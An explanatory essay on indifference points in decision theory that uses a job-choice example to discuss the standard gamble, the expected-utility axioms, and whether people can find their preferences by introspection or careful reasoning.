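# Knowing One's Own Preferences: Indifference Points, Introspection and Careful Consideration

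## What an indifference point is and why decision theory needs it

An indifference point is the probability, or the amount of money, at which a person regards two options as equally good. Decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given their beliefs and values, uses these points to measure how much a person values an outcome. A decision theorist looks for a gamble that the person finds exactly as good as the outcome, and calculates the value from the odds. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed the idea in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944, and most later work builds on theirs.

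The measurement works only if someone can find the indifference point, and usually only the person whose preferences are being measured can do that. How people find it, and how well, matters to anyone who relies on reports of what people want, including developers who train AI systems on human judgements.

### From a ranking to a measurement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Indifference is also a comparison: a person is indifferent between two options when they find each at least as good as the other.

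Suppose outcome A is the job you most want, B is your present job, and C is no job at all. You prefer A to B and B to C. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. So far, any numbers in the right order will do, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 99 and 0.

That freedom causes no problem while every option is certain. Now suppose you may either keep B or take a lottery, which in decision theory means any option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. This lottery gives you A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. The orthodox rule ranks options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If p is 0.6, the rule can give opposite advice for two sets of numbers that rank the jobs in the same order. With 3, 2 and 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 2.2 against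 2 for your present job, so you should gamble. With 100, 99 and 0, it has 60 against 99, so you should stay put.

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalist" economists of the early twentieth century held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, those choices reveal the order of their preferences but not how far apart the drinks are in utility. If the ordinalists were right, the rule of maximising expected utility would often give advice that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. To avoid this, one needs to know where the utility of coffee lies between that of milk and that of tea. Ramsey saw that one can learn this from choices between lotteries.

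### The standard gamble

The procedure for finding it is called the standard gamble. You first fix the ends of the scale, say u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. These numbers are a convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. You then compare B for certain with the lottery at different values of p. Suppose you would rather keep your present job at p = 0.5 but would take the gamble at p = 0.9. The indifference point lies somewhere between, so you try 0.6 (keep the job), then 0.8 (gamble), and keep narrowing the gap until neither option seems better. If this happens at p = 0.7, your present job must have the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

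In general, write p* for the indifference point. Indifference means that

u(B) = p* × u(A) + (1 − p*) × u(C),

and solving for p* gives

p* = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

The indifference point is therefore a fraction: the distance from no job up to your present job, divided by the distance from no job up to the job you most want. Choosing different numbers for u(A) and u(C) doesn't change it. If u(A) were 5 and u(C) were 1, then u(B) would be 3.8, and the fraction would still be 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. The method needs only a small change for outcomes off the end of the scale. If a job D is even better than A, you look for a lottery between D and C that is as good as getting A for certain. If the chance of D is x, then u(D) = 1/x on the scale where u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

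The fraction doesn't measure how strongly a person cares about the outcomes. Two people with the same indifference point of 0.7 can care about their jobs to different degrees, because the difference in value between C and A may be enormous for one of them and slight for the other.

The 0.7 is a *probability equivalent*, the chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst that makes a gamble exactly as good as a given sure outcome. One can also hold the gamble fixed and vary the sure outcome, usually a sum of money. The sum that a person regards as exactly as good as the gamble is its *certainty equivalent*. Most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, so their certainty equivalent for that gamble is below $100.

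Certainty equivalents are older than the theory. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) describes the St. Petersburg game of 1713, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth toss. The average payoff is infinite, yet Fishburn thinks anyone but the very rich would gladly sell a ticket for about $25 or $30. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer took the utility of a gain to be its square root, which makes the lowest selling price a little under $6.

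### What the axioms guarantee

The standard gamble as described is odd because it has to assume that you rank lotteries by expected utility in order to find your utilities. The textbook's reply is that the method applies the rule backwards, from choices to utilities, and that measuring any hidden quantity requires some assumption about how it relates to what one can observe. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to succeed. Modern presentations mostly follow N. E. Jensen's 1967 axioms, as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* points out; the original version had no explicit independence axiom.

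*Completeness* requires that for any two options, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that your preferences do not form a cycle. *Continuity*, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* puts it, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you are indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. In this wording, continuity is more or less the claim that an indifference point exists.

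Jensen's version assumes less, requiring only that some gamble between A and C is better than B and that some other gamble is worse. The HET Website's proof derives the indifference point from this. It takes the least upper bound of all the chances of A at which the lottery is no better than B, your present job. If the lottery were worse than B at that chance, then by continuity it would also be worse at some slightly higher chance, so the bound would not be an upper bound. If it were better than B, then by continuity it would also be better at some slightly lower chance, so the bound would not be the least one. Since the lottery is neither worse nor better than B at that chance, completeness implies that you are indifferent between them.

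Both axioms have critics. Against continuity, a person might prefer A to their present job, B, but prefer B to every lottery between A and C, however good the odds of getting A. The standard gamble finds no indifference point for them. Many people will say, for example, that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. I think this is a fair reply to the general objection, though it does not show that every person has an indifference point for every outcome. Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different. For example, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

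*Independence* requires that your preference between two lotteries stay the same when you mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. This means a lottery with a higher chance of A, and a correspondingly lower chance of C, is always better, so there is only one indifference point. More practically, independence lets you use that point in decisions other than the one in which you found it.

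Suppose your employer runs into trouble. If you stay, you have a 0.8 chance of keeping B and otherwise get C. A rival firm offers you a 0.58 chance of A and otherwise C. You have never compared these two options, but you found B exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of A, and independence lets you substitute that lottery for B. Staying is then as good as a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of A, so the rival's offer is slightly better. Without independence, the 0.7 would apply only to the choice that produced it.

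People often violate independence, and not obviously through carelessness. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the encyclopedia's version uses a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing, many of the same people choose the second. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those 66 pay the same whichever option people pick. Independence therefore requires people who take the safer option the first time to take it the second time too. For someone with Allais's preferences, an indifference point found by comparing a gamble with a *certain* job may mislead when the job is at risk, as it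 is with the troubled employer.

### What the theorem leaves open

Lara Buchak writes in *Decision Theory* that it is unclear whether people can find their precise utility functions by introspection. She thinks the theorem gets around this difficulty, because a person's preferences between pairs of options are enough to determine the whole function. A person can therefore still use the advice to maximise expected utility even if her utility function is "opaque to her".

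This helps, but I think less than it may appear to, at least for the person who has to decide. You no longer need to find the number 0.7 by introspection, but you still need to know whether you prefer your present job to the lottery at 0.69 and at 0.71, and no axiom addresses how you would know. Continuity implies that the indifference point exists, as the least upper bound in the proof, but not that anyone can locate it.

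An observer may avoid the problem by watching what you choose. Some economists hold that a preference is just a disposition to choose. If so, preferences are automatically complete whenever a person has to choose something. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, you have a preference before you choose, and you could be wrong about what it is.

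The axioms also don't mention how strongly you feel. Fishburn contrasts them on this point with the older approach of the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A follower of Bernoulli finds the sum midway in value between $0 and $100 by looking for the amount x at which you prefer $100 to x exactly as strongly as you prefer x to $0, which is $40 in Fishburn's example. A follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern looks for the sure amount that is as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. The two amounts may differ. So a person who tries to reach an indifference point by gauging how much they want each job is using something outside the theorem, and still has to work out how those feelings bear on risk.

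How precisely you need to know your indifference point depends on the offer. Suppose you can place it only between 0.6 and 0.8, and an offer arrives with a 0.65 chance of A. If your true point is 0.6, you should accept, and refusing loses you 0.05 on the utility scale. If it is 0.8, you should refuse, and accepting loses you 0.15, which is 15 per cent of the distance between no job and the job you most want. An offer at 0.3 or 0.95 would be easy to decide, but you would hardly need a utility function for it. The same uncertainty affects whether to leave the troubled employer. Staying is now worth anything from 0.48 to 0.64, against 0.58 for the rival, so you should stay only if your present job is worth more than about 0.725.

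There are three possible answers to how you would know the point. The first is that it already exists and you can find it by looking inward. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) describes a version of this as an "article of faith" among researchers who study values: people have reasonably well-defined opinions, and careful questioning brings them out. The second is that you have to work the point out by weighing the probabilities and how strongly you feel about the outcomes. The third is that it does not exist until someone asks, which would help explain why different methods of asking can produce different points.

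The last two are harder to tell apart than they seem. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. If your basic values determine the answer, constructing a preference means working out that answer, and you can get it wrong. If they allow several answers, there may be no true indifference point between 0.6 and 0.8 before anyone asks, and it is unclear in what sense taking the 0.65 gamble could be a mistake.

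## Finding the point by introspection

On the simplest view, you consider the two options and notice which one you prefer, and your indifference point is where that preference switches. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started close to this view. They asked readers to accept, for the moment, that a person has a "clear intuition of preference" between any two imagined events. They thought it natural that this person could also compare combinations of events with stated probabilities.

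That extension requires much more of intuition than choosing between tea and coffee, which most people can do. If intuition is equally clear for every gamble, you can also tell whether you prefer your present job to a 0.69 chance of the job you most want, and to a 0.6999 chance. If you start with the range from 0.5 to 0.9 and halve it with each question, ten clear answers will place your indifference point to within 0.0004. Probably no one's intuition is this good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed the assumption to build a theory of measurement, but they had no experimental evidence for it.

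### Asking people and watching them

The statistician Leonard Savage was suspicious of introspection in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Loosely speaking, he took preferring one act to another to mean that you would choose it if they were the only two available. He saw that this test can't detect indifference, because someone who is indifferent still has to pick one. One could ask the person whether they chose haphazardly or from a definite feeling of preference, but Savage found this "especially objectionable". He thought it very important that people's decisions, rather than their answers to introspective questions, should settle what they prefer, at least in principle.

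Savage suggested adding a small bonus instead. If you are indifferent between your present job and a gamble, adding any bonus, however small, to either one should make you choose it. He admitted that this test partly begs the question, because the tester has to know what counts as a small bonus for you.

In the job example, suppose your indifference point is 0.7 and the bonus is worth 0.01 on the scale from no job to the job you most want. At p = 0.695 you slightly prefer your present job, but adding the bonus to either option would make you choose it, so you pass the test for indifference. You would also pass at any other p between 0.69 and 0.71. A smaller bonus narrows that range, but it may also be too small for you to bother thinking about. Savage noticed a similar problem with prizes, since a person might not consider a question carefully for a penny and might change their answer for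 a dollar.

Savage discussed ways of questioning people at more length when he turned to probability. Suppose a man is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. We could ask him, which Savage called direct interrogation. Or we could have him pick an egg and offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good. Savage preferred the second method in principle, because a state of mind that affects only what people say has little to do with how they act under uncertainty.

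Watching people choose can be expensive, and one choice may prevent you from observing another. In Savage's example, a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, you can no longer find out how he ranks the other two, because any further choice is between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, someone draw two of them at random, and the man get whichever of the two he ranked higher. In the same way, you could rank your present job among gambles running from 0.50 to 0.90. This would give you a reason to rank the job accurately, but you would still have to know where it belonged in your preferences.

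Savage also allowed a third method, between asking and watching, which is to ask people what they *would* do in a given situation. He thought this a compromise for researchers who want to predict behaviour, but "just the right one" for people who want to check their own decisions for consistency. The standard gamble usually works this way, since few researchers can assign real jobs by lottery. People have to know what they would do in order to say it, so anyone who uses Savage's theory to make their own decisions needs self-knowledge, even though Savage himself didn't need reports of feelings.

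### Detection by an inner sense

In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne separates two claims about self-knowledge that people often confuse. The first, which he calls *peculiar access*, is that you have a way of learning about your own mind that you can't use on anyone else's. The second, *privileged access*, is that your beliefs about your own mind are more likely to be knowledge than your beliefs about other people's. The first could be true without the second, since you might have a special way of telling that you are anxious and still be quite bad at it.

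Byrne gives the example of Jim, who sits in his office and believes that he wants a cup of tea. Jim doesn't need to watch himself to learn this, and we would rarely question it. He earns that trust by drinking the tea and being visibly satisfied. Byrne thinks such beliefs are less secure when they concern larger ambitions. If Jim believes that he wants to run the company, or to stay single forever, it would not be unusual to ask whether he really does. A preference between your present job and a 0.65 chance of a better one seems closer to these cases than to the tea. You may make such a choice only once, so you have few chances to earn the same trust.

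According to the inner-sense theory, people detect their mental states with something like an internal scanner. Byrne traces the idea to John Locke, who compared our perception of our own minds with that of external things. If this theory is right, you learn that you prefer your present job to a gamble in roughly the way you learn that a kettle is hot.

This could deliver "I prefer B to this gamble", where B is your present job, but it is much harder to see how it could deliver 0.7. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, utilities are representations of other facts about a person, not numbers written in the head. In the standard gamble, those facts are preferences between options. The 0.7 summarises how you would compare your job with a whole range of gambles, so there need not be any single state for a scanner to find. You would have to scan your preference at 0.5, 0.9, 0.6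 and so on, and the result would be only as precise as the scanner was near the point where your preference switches.

Perhaps the scanner could instead detect how strongly you want each job, but it would have to measure the *size* of the gaps between your desires accurately. You would then still have to work out a choice under risk from those sizes, which is reasoning rather than detection.

Byrne objects more generally that the inner-sense theory is "extravagant", because it requires a mechanism that we don't need for knowing about anything else. He also argues against using it for some mental states and a different account for others. If people knew their sensations by a scanner and their beliefs by reasoning, we should expect to meet someone whose scanner had broken while her reasoning still worked. If asked whether her shin itched, she would say that it probably did, because she had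 just caught herself scratching it. Byrne thinks this never seems to happen. If he is right, that is some evidence that people know all their mental states by one basic capacity, but that capacity could still be a scanner. To argue against the scanner, he also needs the claim that ordinary reasoning is enough for knowing all of them.

### Looking at the jobs instead of the mind

Byrne's own account starts from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, as you would if they had asked whether there *will* be one, rather than examining your mind. Byrne turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule is odd because a fact is often poor evidence that anyone believes it. Your car can easily be low on petrol without your believing that it is. But the rule hardly ever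 gives you a false belief about what you believe, since concluding that the car is low on petrol involves believing that it is. This holds even if you are wrong about the petrol. The rule doesn't work for other people, because you would credit them with knowing everything you know, such as what is in your pocket.

Philosophers call this a *transparency* account, because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world. Desire poses a difficulty for the account, because you can want something to be true when it isn't. Byrne notes that several philosophers think the account fails here because they see no question about the world that could stand in for "Do I want this?".

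Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends and extends Byrne's answer, which is that you find out whether you want something by asking whether it is desirable. "Desirable" here means having qualities such as being pleasant or excellent, which are qualities of the thing, not of your mind. Roche adds that the judgement should take everything into account. Learning the tuba might be desirable because you love music and know a great teacher, but undesirable because you have no time and a bad back. You want to learn it if you judge it desirable overall. Roche thinks people can usually reach such verdicts quickly and without much effort, though he admits that it is unclear how.

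The transparency account extends easily from wanting to preferring. To find out whether you prefer your present job to a gamble, you ask which is better, and you think about the pay, the colleagues and the risk of having no job. If your job seems better, you conclude that you prefer it. So the account can also explain how you arrive at "I prefer B to this gamble" without appealing to a scanner.

This method is harder to trust as the options get closer. It is reliable because, in Byrne's words, desires "tend to line up" with beliefs about what is desirable. A rough match may be enough at 0.3 or 0.95, but it doesn't follow that the two match closely enough to separate 0.69 from 0.71. It is also unclear what you are meant to attend to. A short commute is a quality of a job, but you can't learn from the qualities of either job how much a 0.3 chance of ending up with neither should count. You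 have to weigh that chance against what you stand to gain, and then you are mostly working the answer out, even though you are looking at the world while you do it.

People sometimes don't want at all what they judge to be desirable. Roche discusses an example in which Byrne lies miserably on the sofa, knows that a bike ride by the river would be desirable, and doesn't want to go. Byrne replies that his example is not a problem for the method, because he wouldn't use it here: he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, although he doesn't think it the better option.

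A similar case could easily arise with the jobs. Suppose you judge that a 0.75 chance of the job you most want is better than staying put, but you wouldn't hand in your notice for anything below 0.8. If your preference is your judgement of what is better, your indifference point is below 0.75. If it is your disposition to choose, the point is 0.8, and attending to how good the jobs are will give you the wrong number. Byrne's reply is less helpful here because, while you are still deciding, you may not yet have an intention that could give you reason to distrust your judgement.

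### Close to the indifference point

Both accounts allow that you can know which option you prefer when the difference is large. Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) implies that you can't always know this when the difference is small. He called a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, and he argued that hardly any conditions are luminous. His example is a person who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so gradually that they don't notice any change from one moment to the next.

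The same argument applies to a series of gambles in which the chance of the job you most want is 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on. Suppose again that your indifference point is exactly 0.70, and that whenever you prefer your present job, you know that you do.

1. At 0.50 you prefer your present job, so you know that you prefer it.
2. The gamble at 0.51 seems almost exactly as attractive, so you are almost as confident there that you prefer your job. If you were wrong at 0.51, your confidence at 0.50 would be too unreliable to count as knowledge. So you must prefer your job at 0.51 too.
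3. Since you prefer it at 0.51, you know that you do, and the same reasoning takes you to 0.52.

After twenty steps, it follows that you prefer your job at 0.70, but at 0.70 you are indifferent. Williamson would give up the assumption that you always know what you prefer. At some point before 0.70, you prefer your job without being in a position to know it.

The size of the region where this happens depends on how well you can tell the gambles apart by how attractive they seem. Suppose you can't reliably distinguish gambles within 0.05 of each other. To know that you prefer your job at some p, you must then also prefer it at every gamble up to p + 0.05, so p has to be below 0.65. By the same reasoning, you know that you prefer the gamble only above 0.75. You therefore can't know which option you prefer in a band 0.10 wide, even though you prefer one of them everywhere except at 0.70.

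You also can't know that you are indifferent. Indifference holds at a single point, and any margin for error, however small, includes gambles on either side where you have a preference. You can know only that the point lies between 0.65 and 0.75. To *know that you know* which option you prefer, you need a second margin on top of the first, which widens the range to between 0.60 and 0.80.

Even the narrower range doesn't settle whether to stay with the troubled employer, because staying is worth between 0.52 and 0.60 and the rival's offer is worth 0.58.

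The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But I don't think it depends on the vagueness of "prefer", at least for anyone who accepts the axioms of expected utility, which imply that your preference switches at one exact chance. Step 2 assumes only that you can't know something if you would have been just as sure, and wrong, in a nearly identical case. It doesn't assume that an extra 0.01 can never change what you prefer.

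A better reply is that the gambles come with numbers. The person warming up through the morning has no thermometer, but you can read that one gamble offers 0.69 and another 0.70. You could decide that you prefer your job up to 0.69 and no further, and your confidence would then stop abruptly where your preference does. This blocks step 2. But if you could as easily have drawn the line at 0.67 or 0.73, you were right by luck, and most people would not call that knowledge. To know, you would need a reason for choosing 0.70, and introspection doesn't seem to supply one.

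One can also deny that your preference and your belief about it are separate things. If sincerely judging that you prefer your job is part of what makes it true that you prefer it, your confidence can't extend past the point where the preference ends. This reply is fairly strong if preferences are judgements about which option is better, but weaker if they are dispositions to choose, since you can be wrong about what you would do. Another drawback is that, on this view, in close cases you may be deciding where your indifference point is rather than discovering it.

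Finally, you might not need to know what you prefer. You could be 80 per cent confident that you prefer your job at 0.66 and act on that. But people can be unsure of their own confidence too. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes a woman who will be certain that a coin landed heads if it does, and will stay 50 per cent confident of heads if it lands tails. If she could tell that she was still at 50 per cent, she could work out that the coin had landed tails. She stays there only because she isn't sure that 50 per cent is her level of confidence.

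Zollman and Dorst point out that she will find it hard to stay ignorant of her own confidence if she knows that she reliably acts on it, because she could infer it from the price she sets on a bet. Her ignorance can last only if the link between her confidence and her actions is also unreliable.

They are writing about belief, but something similar should hold for preference. If you knew that you always chose what you preferred, you could find out your preference at 0.68 by seeing what you chose, and Savage's approach would work where introspection failed. But if your choices are also erratic near 0.70, you can learn little from a single choice. You would need to face the same choice many times without your preferences changing.

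### Outcomes you have never experienced

So far we have assumed that you know what each job is like. Often you don't, especially when it's the job you most want. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this creates a problem for decision theory. If you have never eaten Vegemite, you can't know what it is like for you until you try it. Since what an experience is like often affects how much you value it, you don't know the utility of eating Vegemite, and you can't calculate whether to try it. Even careful introspection seems unable to help, because you have no experience of Vegemite to examine.

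Richard Pettigrew replies in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* that you can treat your own utility as one more thing you are uncertain about. His first example is a room where you will either receive £5 or lose £5, and you don't know which. You don't know how much you value entering the room, but you can handle this by giving each outcome a probability and using those probabilities to average the utilities.

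Vegemite is harder. If it tastes like something you have eaten before, you can list the possible tastes and proceed in the same way. If it may taste like nothing you have ever eaten, you can't make the list. Pettigrew's solution is to skip the tastes and assign probabilities directly to how much you would value eating it:

V(A) = Σ u × P(my utility for A is u).

Suppose you think your utility for eating Vegemite is equally likely to be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30. The average is −18, so not eating it is the better choice if that has a utility of 0.

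One objection is that the probabilities are arbitrary. For all you know, fifteen different tastes would give you −50 and only one would give you −100, in which case −50 should be fifteen times as likely. Pettigrew accepts this, but says the same problem comes up whenever we have little evidence. Usually you will have some evidence, such as your friends' faces as they bite into their toast. Paul doubts that such evidence is always reliable. Parents, for example, may feel pressure to say that they are glad to have had children. Pettigrew answers that you can allow for this by giving some probability to a parent saying so when it isn't true. Paul also worries that you have to decide which people are enough like you for their experience to count, and this worry seems harder to answer.

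Pettigrew's method can give you an indifference point for a job you have never done, as long as you average the job's possible utilities and not the indifference points they imply. You know what having no job and having your present job are like, so you can set their utilities at 0 and 1. If the job you most want is equally likely to be worth 1.25 or 2 to you, its expected utility is 1.625, and your indifference point is 1/1.625, or about 0.62. Averaging the indifference points for the two possible utilities, 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5, would give 0.65, which is too high.

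If you knew what the other two outcomes were worth but were unsure whether your *present* job had a utility of 0.5 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the answer would be 0.65. So the same two possible indifference points can lead to different answers, depending on which outcome you are unsure about. You are unlikely to learn this by noticing how you feel about a gamble.

Pettigrew concedes that some experiences raise a different problem, because they change what you value. Someone who now prefers their friends' company to a child's may find that this reverses after they become a parent. Similarly, you might take a demanding job while caring mostly about your evenings, and come to care mostly about the work. In standard decision theory, you use your present utilities to decide, but it seems wrong to ignore the utilities you will have when you are doing the job. Pettigrew thinks the theory needs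 extending to deal with this. Even if you could find your present indifference point perfectly by introspection, you would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

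## Working the point out by careful consideration

If you can't tell by introspection whether you prefer your present job to a 0.68 chance of a better one, you may still be able to work it out. You have some idea of how bad it would be to have no job and how much better the job you most want would be, and you know what a 0.68 chance is. Careful consideration is the view that you have to weigh these things against each other to find your indifference point. The term is a label for several related views rather than an established theory.

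### From feelings to a probability

As before, A is the job you most want, B is your present job and C is no job. You could work out your indifference point in five steps.

1. Imagine living with each outcome in some detail, including the parts you don't usually notice.
2. Judge how large the step from C up to B feels compared with the step from B up to A.
3. Turn that ratio into a probability.
4. Compare your present job with gambles a little better and a little worse than the one you arrived at.
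5. If these comparisons disagree with the calculation, revise whichever judgement you trust least.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How to determine your utility function*, similarly tells readers to ask which outcome they would consider good news rather than what they would do, because people who imagine choosing start to worry about how others would see the choice. For uncertain outcomes, it roughly advises readers to multiply and accept the answer.

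There is some reason to multiply each outcome's value by its probability instead of judging the whole gamble by feeling. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a study in which people said what they would pay for car safety devices. On average they offered only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If feelings respond this weakly to probabilities, it seems better to use them only to judge the outcomes.

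Suppose the step from C to B feels r times as large as the step from B to A. Put u(C) at 0 and count the step from B to A as one unit. Then u(B) = r and u(A) = r + 1, and the formula for the indifference point becomes

p* = r / (1 + r).

You can reach the same result by thinking about odds. The gamble gains you one unit with probability p and otherwise loses you r units. It is exactly as good as your present job when p = (1 − p) × r, which means that the odds of winning, p / (1 − p), equal r. If losing your job would be twice as large a change as getting the better one, then r = 2, and you are indifferent when there are two chances of winning for every chance of losing. That puts your indifference point at 2/3, or about 0.67.

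You are probably not sure that r is exactly 2. If it could be anything from 1.5 to 3, your indifference point is between 0.60 and 0.75, so you still don't know whether to accept a 0.65 chance of A. In the troubled employer example, staying was better only if your present job had a utility above about 0.725, which means an r above about 2.6. You can at least ask yourself whether the drop to no job is more than 2.6 times as large as the rise to the best job.

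The calculation doesn't make your judgement any finer. To separate 0.69 from 0.71, you would have to tell a ratio of 2.23 from one of 2.45, and few people can judge their feelings that precisely. Rougher questions are easier to answer and still help. If the drop feels larger than the rise, your indifference point is above 0.5. If it feels more than three times as large, the point is above 0.75.

The method works less well near the ends of the scale. *Pinpointing Utility*, another forum post, imagines a choice between three dreadful outcomes. The writer gives the best of them a utility of 1, a month of torture 0.999, and a catastrophe costing a couple of hundred billion lives 0, but admits that the 0.999 might come from a failure to grasp the scale. That number implies that the gap between the torture and the catastrophe is 999 times as large as the gap between the torture and the best outcome.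 With a utility of 0.99 the ratio would be 99, and with 0.9999 it would be 9,999. No one can feel the difference between these ratios, though each extra 9 makes the acceptable risk of the catastrophe ten times smaller.

Before you compare gambles, you can check whether your feelings about the outcomes are consistent. If the step from C to B feels like 2 and the step from B to A feels like 1, the step from C to A should feel like 3. Baron describes a similar test that people failed. They would pay little or no more to stop logging in three wilderness areas than in one. Other people, who had to assume that one or two areas were already protected, would pay as much for the next area as for the first.

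Suppose your feelings about jobs behaved the same way, and the whole climb felt like only 2.2. The step from B to A would then have to be 0.2, r would be 10, and your indifference point would be about 0.91 instead of 0.67. Your answer would depend on which two steps you judged.

The next step is to compare your present job with gambles on either side of 0.67, as in the standard gamble. Suppose you still want to keep your job at 0.67 and 0.70, and start to waver only around 0.75. Converting 0.75 back with r = p / (1 − p) gives 3, which is larger than the ratio you felt. Perhaps you forgot about the mortgage when you imagined having no job. Perhaps you dislike the risk itself, or your reaction to the gamble is less reliable than your judgement about the jobs.

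It may also help to describe the choice in two ways. *240 questions for your utility function*, also a forum post, proposes comparing 16 basic values, such as health and self-expression, in all 120 possible pairs. Someone playing alone writes two stories for each pair, one where they gain the first value at the expense of the second and one where they do the reverse. For the jobs, you could imagine giving up a safe job for a chance of A, and then giving up a chance of A for a safe job.

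Some professionals also rely on checks like these. In Baron's example, someone who values a medical treatment at $50 or at two hours of their time should value their time at about $25 an hour. He reports that supporters of this approach believe people can remove inconsistencies by thinking about them. The checks don't show which judgement to change, though, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

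### Whether strength of feeling measures utility

Turning the ratio into a probability is the procedure's weakest step, because it treats the sizes of your feelings as the utilities that govern gambles. Ramsey rejected a similar assumption about belief. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* quotes his argument that a stronger feeling doesn't make a belief stronger, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". You are surer that the floor will hold than that your team will win, but you probably have feelings only about the team. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey moved further from psychology and treated probability as a consistency condition on people who act to maximise expected utility.

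His warning probably applies to wanting too. You may hardly notice your salary arriving each month, while the job you most want is exciting to think about. Going by your feelings, you might then put r at 1 and your indifference point at 0.5. After picturing three months without pay, you might put r at 3 and the point at 0.75. Imagining the outcomes in detail can correct for what you take for granted, but it can also overcorrect, since almost anyone who pictures unemployment vividly enough will feel strongly about it.

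The economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed two kinds of utility in his 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (listed in HET Website's *Expected Utility Hypothesis*). The older kind, which is close to Bernoulli's, is based on strength of desire, and the newer kind, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is based on gambles. They are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to the same outcomes.

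*Pinpointing Utility* allows only the newer notion. According to the post, you may compare utilities and average them weighted by probability, but anything else is a "type error", a programmer's term for using a value as the wrong kind of thing. Suppose you say that spending a day as a whale would be 500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day. You mean that you are indifferent between one sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of being a whale. You don't mean that 500 sandwiches would be just as good as being a whale, since you would soon be sick of them.

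The post also considers someone who has good arguments, unrelated to risk, for valuing each extra year of life as much as the last. It argues that these arguments can't settle the person's utilities. If each year had the same utility, the person ought to take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining life and a 40 per cent chance of killing them. If they think they shouldn't take it, extra years don't all have the same utility for them, however good the arguments. On this view, r is just another way of writing p*, and a *felt* ratio of 2 is no reason to expect an indifference point of 0.67.

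This seems too strong. Someone who refuses a 0.6 chance of a better job usually has a reason, most obviously how bad it would be to have no job. If they gained some savings, losing the job would probably seem less bad, and they would probably accept worse odds. The post's definition settles which number counts as a utility, but feelings can still be evidence of what that number is. Baron defines utility as a measure of how far people achieve their goals, on a scale where one can compare differences. His definition doesn't mention gambles, and he lists the standard gamble and simple ratings as two ways of measuring utility directly. If he is right, either method could give the wrong number in a particular case.

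Ramsey would probably have had some sympathy with this. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he saw that no one can specify a procedure for measuring belief, or anything else, without a fairly rich idea of what the procedure measures and how that thing should behave.

But even if feelings are good evidence of how much you value the outcomes, your attitude to risk also affects which gambles you accept. Suppose you treat a chance p of getting A as if it were p squared, so that a 0.5 chance counts as 0.25. You are then indifferent when p squared equals r / (1 + r), so you need a higher chance of A, even though your feelings about the jobs are the same. Buchak has defended a theory of this general kind, which lets people give extra weight to how badly things could go. Quiggin's 1982 theory of anticipated utility, which he cites in *Expected utility* (2002), belongs to the same family.

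| How much larger the step from C to B feels | Indifference point if p counts as p | Indifference point if p counts as p squared |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| r = 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| r = 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so your attitude to risk can matter more than your uncertainty about r. It can also change whether you should stay with the troubled employer, who offers a 0.8 chance of keeping B, or leave for the rival, who offers a 0.58 chance of A. With r = 2 and ordinary expected utility, staying is worth 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.53 and leaving is worth 0.58, so you should leave. If you square the chances, staying is worth 0.64 × 0.67 = 0.43 and leaving is worth 0.34, so you should stay.

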